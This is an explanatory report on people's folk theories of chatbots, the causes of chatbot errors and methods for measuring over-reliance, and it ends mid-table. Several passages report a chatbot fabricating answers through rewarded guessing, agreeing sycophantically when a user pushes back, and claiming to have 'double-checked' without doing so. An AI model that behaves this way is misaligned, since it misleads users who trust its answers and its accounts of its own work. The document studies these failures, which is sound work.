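# Folk theories of why chatbots err, and how they affect over-reliance

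## How chatbots produce answers and errors, and what a folk theory is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A chatbot's wrong answers often read as well as its right ones, so users must judge which to accept, and they do so partly by their own ideas of how a chatbot works. Some think it looks up stored answers, as a search engine or database does (the retrieval view). Others think it picks likely next words, as autocomplete does (the prediction view). Some treat it as an all-knowing authority whose answer settles the question (the oracle view), and others believe it knows, intends or understands as a person does (the mind view). Each view offers a different explanation for wrong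 answers and suggests checking at different times.

Many people now make these judgements. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults did so daily. About four in ten adults used them to search for information, the most common use, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Some people also encounter the same technology without opening a chatbot. Six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another one in ten were unsure whether they had. Only about one in five adults, or roughly two in five chatbot users, felt extremely or very confident using a chatbot.

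### Folk theories and mental models

A folk theory is a person's informal, often unstated explanation of how a system works, which guides how they use it. In 2011, Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare reviewed the term's use in psychology and anthropology, where it refers to people's everyday causal explanations of things like living creatures and minds. In 2017, Michael DeVito and colleagues applied the term to social media when they studied how Twitter users explained and resisted a change to their feeds.

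Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, applies the term to LLMs and cautions that "folk" describes the way of explaining, not the speaker's level of expertise. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Some of the best-known folk theories began as careful arguments. For instance, "a blurry JPEG of the Web" started as an analogy about data compression and became a folk theory when people used it out of context as a general account of what LLMs are.

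A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to predict what it will do. A folk theory is a mental model that includes an explanation. A user who has noticed that longer questions get better answers has a mental model of sorts, which becomes a folk theory when the user also has an explanation for the pattern.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, observed in a 1983 essay that users' mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that they need not be technically accurate so long as they work. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap, so that a higher setting heats the room faster, is wrong about most thermostats but can still use one to warm the house. The mistake shows only when they turn the dial far up to speed up the heating and then forget to turn it back down.

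Wrong theories of chatbots can be useful in the same way. A person with the retrieval view will ask clear factual questions and, where the fact is well documented, will usually have no reason to doubt the theory. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes treating an AI system like a person as a way to cope with something opaque, one that may work surprisingly well much of the time. Such theories are a problem because they often work and their failures are hard to notice. A user who believes that every answer comes from a stored record has no reason to expect an answer without one.

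### What counts as relying too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong. For example, a traveller asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, the chatbot wrongly says yes, and the traveller makes the trip. If the chatbot correctly says no and the traveller goes anyway, that is under-reliance, which means rejecting an output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

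A sensible overall level of trust does not guarantee this. For example, if eight of a chatbot's ten answers are right, a traveller who accepts eight may still have accepted both wrong answers, which is over-reliance, and rejected two right ones, which is under-reliance.

The traveller could have looked at the museum's own website. Verification here means checking an output against something other than how plausible it sounds, so rereading the answer and finding it convincing does not count.

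Under-reliance also has harms, though they are harder to identify. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, by now an old model, scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial using the same cases, the doctor and the model each assessed the case independently, and the system then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Accuracy reached 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The first trial shows that access to a capable system did not ensure that doctors benefited from it. It does not prove that they rejected good advice, since they may never have obtained that advice from the model.

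### Pretraining: learning what text tends to follow

Finding the source of a chatbot's errors requires a rough understanding of how it works. Lin explains this using four distinctions that folk theories tend to blur. The first is between the training objective and the finished product. The second is between the distribution a model has learned and any single answer drawn from it. The third is among information held in the model, in the current conversation and in outside storage. The fourth is between competence at tasks and agency.

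Training starts with a very large body of text. The model takes in a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more likely. The standard penalty is cross-entropy, which for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Repeated over the whole body of text, these adjustments move the model's probabilities towards the real pattern of the language.

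Lin stresses that training produces an approximation of how likely each continuation is, given the preceding text, rather than a table of ready-made completions. The model retains facts only as a lossy and biased compression of the training text, which Lin calls parametric memory.

Chatbots can give outdated information because developers freeze the weights when training ends, and ordinary use does not change them. If the museum changed its hours after that date, the weights still reflect the old ones.

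Fabrication, often called hallucination, is fluent output that is false or unsupported, and it also stems partly from pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reduce the problem to sorting statements into correct and incorrect. A model can learn to tell good spellings from bad because correct spelling follows patterns that appear in many examples. The birthday of a little-known person follows no pattern. If nothing in the training text lets a model distinguish the true date from 364 false ones, a system that produces plausible text will sometimes produce a false date. On this account, ordinary statistical pressure is enough to cause fabrication, even without a malfunction.

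A stronger claim is that no amount of engineering could remove the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how reliable people perceive LLMs to be, summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can agree with a computable standard of truth on every possible input. The proof rules out perfection, but it doesn't establish how often models err on the questions people ask, and one model could still be far better than another.

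### Post-training and the reward for guessing

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers next train it on curated pairs of instructions and responses. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Both procedures change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the view that they only add a polite filter to an unchanged model.

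The stage could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues argue that common practice encourages guessing instead, and they compare the model to a student facing a hard exam. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it scores *p* points on average, while declining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average and is better than declining only when *p* exceeds one half.

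Developers tune their models to do well on the tests that dominate public leaderboards, and most of those tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the field to change the scoring of these tests. They expect little benefit from adding specialised hallucination tests unless the leading tests stop rewarding guesses.

Human raters' preferences can also encourage errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so making up something plausible can earn a model a higher reward than admitting uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes in its account of post-training that raters also prefer responses that agree with them. This contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

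The evidence is mixed on whether models carry some signal of their own uncertainty that better training could bring out. The same paper cites work in which larger models estimated fairly accurately how likely they were to answer multiple-choice and true-or-false questions correctly. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be correct. The question format may partly explain the difference, and chatbot users seldom ask multiple-choice questions.

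### Sampling: one answer out of many

When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and a separate rule uses them to pick one. The rule may always take the most likely token, but more often it draws at random, with a setting called temperature that makes the probabilities less or more even. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The chosen token is added to the input, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

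Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution of possible answers from the single sample the user sees. Asking the same question again may produce a different answer. An unlucky token also matters more early in an answer than late, because more of the answer builds on it.

Users normally don't see the probabilities behind a chatbot's answer. For a famous person's birthday, nearly all of the probability may be on one date, while for an obscure person it may be spread over dozens. In both cases the chatbot samples a single date and states it with the same grammar and the same assured tone, so readers can't tell the two cases apart by tone.

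### Search, tools and stored memory

Few people now use a model on its own. A chatbot product surrounds the model with software that combines the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents into one long input. If the model's output is a search query or a command to another program, the product runs it and adds the result to the next input. This may repeat several times before the user sees a reply.

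Retrieved material and tools can greatly improve a chatbot's accuracy without any change to the model. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of factual questions on which retrieved material improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6–49.0%. On a test of genomics questions, a system that connected an older model to official databases scored 0.83, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A theory that explains chatbots only as next-word predictors omits the effects of retrieval and tools.

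Memory is particularly confusing, and Lin separates it into three kinds. Parametric memory is stored in the model's weights. Contextual memory is whatever the current input contains, up to a fixed length called the context window. External memory is the logs, user profiles and document stores outside the model, and the product selects items from these to add to the input. When a chatbot "remembers" an allergy that a user mentioned last month, it is probably using a stored note rather than drawing on a change in the model.

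Each added part can also fail. The product may answer from the weights when it should have searched, or the search may return an old page. If a conversation outgrows the context window, the model can lose an instruction given at the start. A stored note can become outdated. Even with the right page in its input, the model may produce a sentence that the page does not support.

Lin holds that LLMs have functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but no human-like understanding and no unified beliefs or intentions. Whether or not Lin is right, a chatbot can invent a citation without any wish to deceive, since the process described above can produce one unaided. Similarly, a chatbot's statement that "I have double-checked this" doesn't show that it checked anything. The *In-Mind* article notes that conversational AI may sound reflective without automatically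 monitoring where its information came from. A tribunal faced a related question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where it held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

### Four errors that look alike

A user who learns that a museum is closed on Mondays, contrary to a chatbot's answer, knows that the answer was wrong but not why. The error could have at least four causes, which call for different checks.

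The chatbot may have found no information about the hours and made up a typical timetable. Asking for a source helps only if the user checks that it exists, because a model can make up sources too. The standard example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers cited AI-generated court decisions that did not exist.

The hours may instead be outdated. In that case, the source is real and once listed those hours, so confirming that it exists will falsely reassure the user. The user can catch this kind of error by checking the source's date.

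Errors are even harder to catch when a chatbot misreads its source. For example, it may link to a working, current page but present the summer hours listed there as the winter hours. Only someone who opens the page and reads it will notice. The citation may add to the problem if users take its presence as proof that the answer is correct.

Sycophantic errors arise during the conversation. The chatbot correctly answers that the museum is shut, the traveller replies "I'm fairly sure it opens on Mondays", and the chatbot apologises and agrees. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check an answer, because the pressure can change it. The traveller can avoid that pressure by asking a neutral question in a new conversation, or can check the museum's website instead.

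### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures part of this problem with a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

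The firm's "hallucination rate" has an exact meaning, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 25% of the answers it gave were wrong.

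The leading models differ widely by this measure. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Developer | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Google | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | 11% | October 2026 |
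| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | OpenAI | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | OpenAI | 59% | November 2026 |

A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate in the table but ranked second among all models for the share of questions it answered correctly. The firm also calculates a net score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% of questions right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and, by the same arithmetic, just under 5% wrong. Claude therefore gave more correct answers, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Gemini's (leaving partial answers aside). For someone who accepts whatever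 appears on the screen, the share of answers that are wrong matters more than the number of correct answers.

The spread fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that guessing depends heavily on what developers reward. The hallucination rate has also changed quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the earlier version of the test. The rise to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra came two months later. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The firm's main ranking of models now includes the hallucination rate as a separate component, with half the weight of accuracy.

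These percentages come from hard questions that test recall, so they don't measure how often everyday answers are wrong. Figures from other sources may use different questions and a different denominator. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, within hours, as 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model that month.

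## Finding out what users believe

An investigator who wants to learn a user's folk theory should ask open questions first and present prepared statements last. Once people have read four ready-made explanations, the investigator can't tell which one they would have given unprompted.

### Open questions, interviews and drawings

An open question lets people answer in their own words. The researcher then codes the answers by listing categories, marking which ones each answer fits, and counting the answers in each category.

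*Building Appropriate Mental Models* (Brachman et al., 2025) studied what 24 employees at a large international technology company believed about an agentic chatbot, one that can take steps on its own. Each employee used it to search for information. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), an account of the study, reports that 17 of the 24 talked about search and only nine mentioned concepts such as large language models. Many judged an answer by simple features such as its length rather than by the credibility of its sources, and participants were highly confident in some incorrect answers. Sixteen wanted more detail about how the system worked, but only 11 of them opened the details on offer.

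Counts like these show what comes to mind first but not what people would reject. The 15 employees who never mentioned language models may still have known about them. People who work at a technology company are also unlikely to be typical users.

The words people use can also misrepresent what they believe. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in the United States and India lacked clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and fell back on words such as "thinking" and "reading". A researcher who codes every "it thinks" as the mind view will count far too many people as holding it.

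Asking people to draw avoids some of these problems. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people who had used chatbots before went through the steps of booking a New York hotel, once with ChatGPT and once with Google's Gemini. The researchers supplied the prompts because people in pilot sessions had typed different things and received inconsistent responses. They stopped each participant just before the booking went through and asked them to draw a diagram of where the data had gone, thinking aloud as they drew.

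The diagrams and interviews yielded four mental models, each with a different role for the chatbot. In one, "Representation", the chatbot stood for its parent company. Participants had simpler and more consistent models of ChatGPT, which relied on another company's booking service, than of Gemini, which used Google's own. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more.

The study was about privacy, but the procedure would suit a study of errors. Participants could ask a chatbot for a fact and then draw where they think the answer came from. A participant with no theory might invent one to fill the page, so the interviewer should make clear that "I have no idea" is an acceptable answer.

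People who take surveys online may use an LLM to write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and LLM-written replies to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical LLM reply had 31 words and four themes, while the typical human reply had 12 words and one theme. Humans were also more likely to want their data deleted (29.6%, against 11.1% of LLM replies). LLM replies could distort a study of folk theories even more, because a chatbot asked how chatbots work will probably give a textbook account of next-word prediction. The researcher would then overestimate how many people believe that chatbots work this way.

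### Focus groups

In a focus group, unlike an individual interview, people have to defend their theories, and the discussion can bring out where each theory came from. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users should expect of it.

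Li and colleagues found that people built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", making sense of their own experiences with chatbots, and drawing analogies to familiar objects. The theories shaped their strategies for dealing with chatbots.

Where a theory came from affects how it can be changed. Someone who has heard the term "machine learning" could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that each correction retrains the model. A clearer term might help that person, but it would do little for someone whose theory comes from seeing a hundred good answers.

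In *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, Di Lodovico (2025) interviewed 20 people about Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found much the same mixture. Some participants reasoned inductively and others deductively, and some of their theories ascribed mental states to the program.

Focus groups are a poor way to find out how common a theory is. The samples are small, and one articulate participant can lead the others to adopt a theory. If six people agree that a chatbot is "basically Google", the investigator can't tell whether all six believed it beforehand. The investigator could largely solve this second problem by having everyone write down an answer before the discussion.

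### Collected metaphors

Researchers can collect metaphors from thousands of people, and respondents find them easier to give than technical explanations. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works", told participants that accuracy was not the point, and had them complete the phrase "AI is like". To keep out AI-written replies, they disabled copying and pasting and dropped 276 replies that closely resembled ChatGPT's own. The final set contained 11,790 metaphors.

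Software then turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped metaphors with similar numbers. This produced 50 clusters covering about 80% of the replies. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 and added a leftover reply to a cluster only if it was similar enough to the cluster's average.

The most common metaphors were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Others included an assistant (8%), a robot (8%), a library (5%), a genie or similar being (4%), a teacher (3%), a friend (2%) and a god (1%).

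The metaphors can be roughly matched to the folk theories, though Cheng and colleagues did not sort them this way. Search engines and libraries fit the retrieval view and together make up 14%. Gods, and some of the genies and teachers, fit the oracle view. No cluster fits the prediction view. At least one participant described a computer predicting the next word, but such replies were too rare or too scattered to form a cluster.

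Over the period, people became less likely to compare AI to a search engine or a computer and more likely to compare it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant. The share of metaphors that portrayed AI as human-like rose by 34%. The researchers measured this by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" was more probable than "it" in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher".

A weakness of that method is that teachers are people, so "he" or "she" fits the sentence whatever the respondent believes about AI. One participant chose a professor "because it always has the answer". This is the oracle view, which doesn't require believing that AI has a mind. The rise may therefore reflect several theories.

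Investigators who collect metaphors should always ask people why they chose them, because the reason is often more useful than the metaphor. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students regarding the concept of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), one student called AI a friend because it is always there, while another called it a helpful friend because its answers are friendly and accurate. Only the second student gave a reason to accept AI's answers. The first student's reason is about company and leaves open whether the student believes what AI says.

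People's metaphors for AI are somewhat related to their attitudes towards it. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in how much people in the American sample said they trusted AI. Adding the metaphors and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21%. But the question was about AI in general, and some respondents had the Terminator in mind. Saying that you trust AI is also not the same as accepting a wrong answer from it.

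### Closed survey items

A closed item offers fixed answers, so a pollster can put it to a representative sample and report a percentage. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighted to match the population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the poll's public dataset, gives the answers to a question about what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt:

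| Answer chosen | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the next-word answer and 44% the database. Comparisons between groups are less precise than the figures for the whole sample. If "regular users" means the 30% or so who used chatbots at least sometimes, their margin of error is closer to six points. The poll can't rule out a small advantage for regular users, but it does show that use alone doesn't teach most people how chatbots work.

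Frequent users were more likely than non-users to know how AI systems learn to write. When the pollsters asked, 39% of adults correctly chose reading huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. But frequent users were apparently no better informed about what a chatbot does when they enter a question, which is the knowledge relevant to deciding whether to check its answer.

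The poll also asked what "hallucination" means in AI. About half of adults (51%) knew that it refers to AI making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The question partly tests vocabulary. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant may not know the term, and knowing it doesn't guarantee that a person will ever suspect an answer. Non-users scored slightly higher than users (52% to 49%), but the gap is too small to mean much.

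Closed questions mislead mainly through their answer options. Respondents with no theory still have to pick an option, and "a database" sounds plausible. "Guessing" may also put off people who know about next-word prediction but think the word makes a usually correct system sound unreliable.

### Ratings of mental capacities

The four options in the Searchlight question leave out the mind view, unless the hidden-human option counts. Psychologists measure this view by asking people to what extent a chatbot has a given mental capacity, such as planning or feeling fear.

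Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT on 20 capacities, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The ratings formed two groups. Capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, averaged 59, while those related to experience, such as happiness and guilt, averaged 12. On a separate question about consciousness, 57% of participants allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious, but half of all participants gave a rating of 6 or lower, so the 57% figure is rather misleading on its own.

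Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found a similar pattern with 40 capacities and a seven-point scale. Their 470 participants gave LLMs an average of 4.60 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for bodily ones such as feeling tired. Investigators should therefore score each kind of capacity separately, because a single average would not distinguish a user who thinks a chatbot reasons from one who thinks it cares.

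Ratings are easy to shift. Before the survey, Chen and colleagues showed most participants a video of less than five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion version gave higher cognitive ratings (5.00, against 4.47 for everyone else) and emotional ratings (2.15 against 1.62). The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities that the video had mentioned. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings. A friendly introduction to "your AI companion" at the top of a questionnaire could plausibly have a similar effect.

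High ratings are also ambiguous. Both studies counted "knowing" and memory among the intellectual capacities, and someone with the retrieval view could rate a chatbot highly on both because a database in some sense remembers everything.

Ratings also do not always match behaviour, so asking about trust at the end of a survey cannot replace observing which advice people accept. Participants in the study by Colombatto and colleagues also answered questions about the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice labelled as ChatGPT's. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (correlation 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice (correlation −0.10).

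### Mixed theories and half-right answers

People often hold several theories at once, though each of these methods makes it tempting to assign every user just one. In the study by Brachman and colleagues, 17 of the 24 people talked about search and nine mentioned language models, so at least two did both. The Searchlight figures imply a similar mixture. Since 39% knew that AI learns from huge amounts of text and only 28% chose next-word prediction, at least 11% of adults gave the right answer about how AI is trained but a wrong one about how it responds. Many of them may think that a chatbot learned from text on the internet and now looks things up in it.

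A user may also apply different theories to different tasks, treating a chatbot as a search engine when checking opening hours and as a sympathetic listener after a bad day. The answer to a single question about "AI" would depend on which use came to mind.

Users' answers are also hard to score. The Searchlight analysis counts "database" as wrong, and it is wrong as a description of a language model. But many chatbots now search before they reply, and a user who has seen one list its sources may choose "database" as the closest description. The 17 employees who spoke of search had just used a chatbot to search for information, so they were at least partly right.

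This makes it hard to say how common the retrieval view is, and the estimates vary widely with the method.

| Study | What people did | Share describing search or lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Brachman and colleagues | Talked about a chatbot they had just used | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Searchlight poll | Chose one of four answers | 45% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Completed "AI is like" | 14% |

The studies differ in their participants, dates, products and questions, so we can't use one figure to correct another. The share of people who expect a chatbot to look things up could also be higher than 45%, since some who chose next-word prediction may expect that too.

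The belief that matters for over-reliance is that every answer is already stored before the user asks. People who believe this don't expect a chatbot to make things up. The broader belief that it "looks things up" is also held by people who think it sometimes searches, and they can still expect it to make something up when the search fails. The Searchlight item counts both groups in the same 45%.

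Separate true-or-false statements can tell users' folk theories apart. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, used such statements to measure people's understanding of a debugging task before and after they used a chatbot. Participants rated their confidence in each statement, and they scored well only if they were strongly confident in the true ones and strongly doubted the false ones. These ratings show how firmly someone holds a belief and whether it has changed, which interviews don't readily do. If the statements were about why chatbots err, a person could also agree with two theories at once.

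### Questions to ask, and how to code the replies

An investigator with ten minutes per person could ask these questions in order. The first five need open-ended answers, and the person should have a chatbot they actually use in front of them.

1. What happens between the moment you send a question and the moment the answer appears?
2. Where did the information in this particular answer come from?
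3. If this answer turned out to be wrong, how could that have happened?
4. If you asked the same question again tomorrow, would you get the same answer? Why?
5. Which of your last few answers did you check, and what did you check them against?
6. How confident are you that each of these is true or false? "It sometimes searches the web before it answers." "Every answer it gives was stored somewhere before I asked." "It can cite an article that does not exist." "If it doesn't know, it will always say so."

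The third question is the most valuable because the theories differ most in how they explain errors. In the last question, the first and third statements are true of many current products, and the second and fourth are false.

Coders should mark every view that a reply contains and record separately whether the reply is accurate for the product in use. Two people should code the same replies without seeing each other's marks. When a view is rare, their raw agreement can overstate how reliable the coding is. For example, if each coder marks the prediction view in 10 of 100 replies, they would agree on about 82 replies by chance. If they actually agree on 90, they have reached only 8 of the 18 possible agreements beyond chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is then 8/18, or about 0.44, which suggests that the coding rules need work.

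Three invented replies to the first question show the main difficulties.

A user who says "It goes off and finds the answer, like Google, and puts it into a nice sentence" is expressing the retrieval view. The coder should check whether the chatbot did search on that occasion and, if so, mark the description as partly accurate. The interviewer should follow up by asking what the chatbot does when it finds nothing. A user who answers "It tells you" will probably trust an invented answer, while one who answers "It makes something up" may not.

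When a user says of a chatbot, "It has a think about it and then tells you," the coder should leave the remark uncoded for now. "Has a think" may be only a figure of speech, so the interviewer should ask what the thinking consists of. An answer about weighing up what the user really needs would support the mind view, whereas an answer like "you know, processing" would not.

The reply *"It predicts the words, but it's read everything, so it's basically never wrong"* needs two codes, prediction and oracle. A multiple-choice item would have scored this person as correct and missed the oracle belief, which is more likely to stop them checking answers. Their reply to the third question, about how an answer could be wrong, will help show which theory they use when an answer matters.

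## Measuring over-reliance

Researchers measure over-reliance by planting errors in a chatbot's answers and counting how many of those errors people accept. Interviewers can learn that someone thinks a chatbot is "basically never wrong", but not whether that person will accept a particular wrong answer.

### The standard experiment

The researcher chooses questions that have a definite right answer but are hard for participants to answer alone. Participants don't need the chatbot if the questions are too easy, and they have no way to judge its answers if the questions are impossible. The chatbot answers some questions correctly and others wrongly, and participants then give a final answer to each.

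In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a laboratory version with 359 people and seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

A third of the participants worked on the puzzles alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

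### Agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance

Three rates summarise the results of such an experiment:

- Agreement rate = final answers that match the chatbot's ÷ all questions
- Over-reliance rate = wrong chatbot answers accepted ÷ all wrong chatbot answers
- Under-reliance rate = right chatbot answers rejected ÷ all right chatbot answers

In Shaw and Nave's laboratory study, the over-reliance rate was 79.8% and the under-reliance rate was 7.3% on puzzles where people consulted the chatbot.

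The agreement rate is the easiest to calculate, because it doesn't require knowing which answers were right. But it doesn't show whether the answers a person accepted were the right ones, as in the example of the traveller who accepted eight out of ten. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculate in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if an AI system gets 70% of two-option questions right, a person who agrees with it 70% of the time could score anything from 40% to 100%.

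A combined score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised such a score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode 37.7% of it when it came with explanations and 40.0% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers should therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

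### Measures that use a first answer

When a final answer matches the chatbot's, the person may have followed the chatbot or may have thought the same all along. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer, see the advice and then answer again. Their measures leave out questions on which the first answer already matched the advice. On two-option questions, four outcomes remain:

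| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios follow from these outcomes:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

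Suppose a participant starts out wrong on ten questions where the advice is right, and switches to the advice on four. Their RAIR is 0.4. If they start out right on five questions where the advice is wrong, and keep their answer on three, their RSR is 0.6. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier rather than a chatbot. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. People therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the advice was. The researchers instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

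*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts these measures to LLMs and includes a ratio that shows this problem. It divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means people show no ability to tell right advice from wrong. The hotel-review averages give a ratio of about 1.05. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39% while RSR hardly changed, which raised the ratio to about 1.27.

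Published over-reliance rates are often not comparable, because researchers define the term differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten judged reliance from the advice and the final answer, while another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it, the first definition counts this as over-reliance, but the second leaves it out.

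### When suspicion pays

Reducing over-reliance doesn't always make people more accurate. Suppose two groups answer two-option questions with a chatbot's help. Group A accepts 90% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Group B is more suspicious and accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

Let *c* be the share of questions the chatbot gets right, *a* the share of right answers a group accepts and *w* the share of wrong answers it accepts. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so

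group accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *w*).

When the chatbot is right 90% of the time, group A scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%.

| Chatbot accuracy | Group A | Group B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
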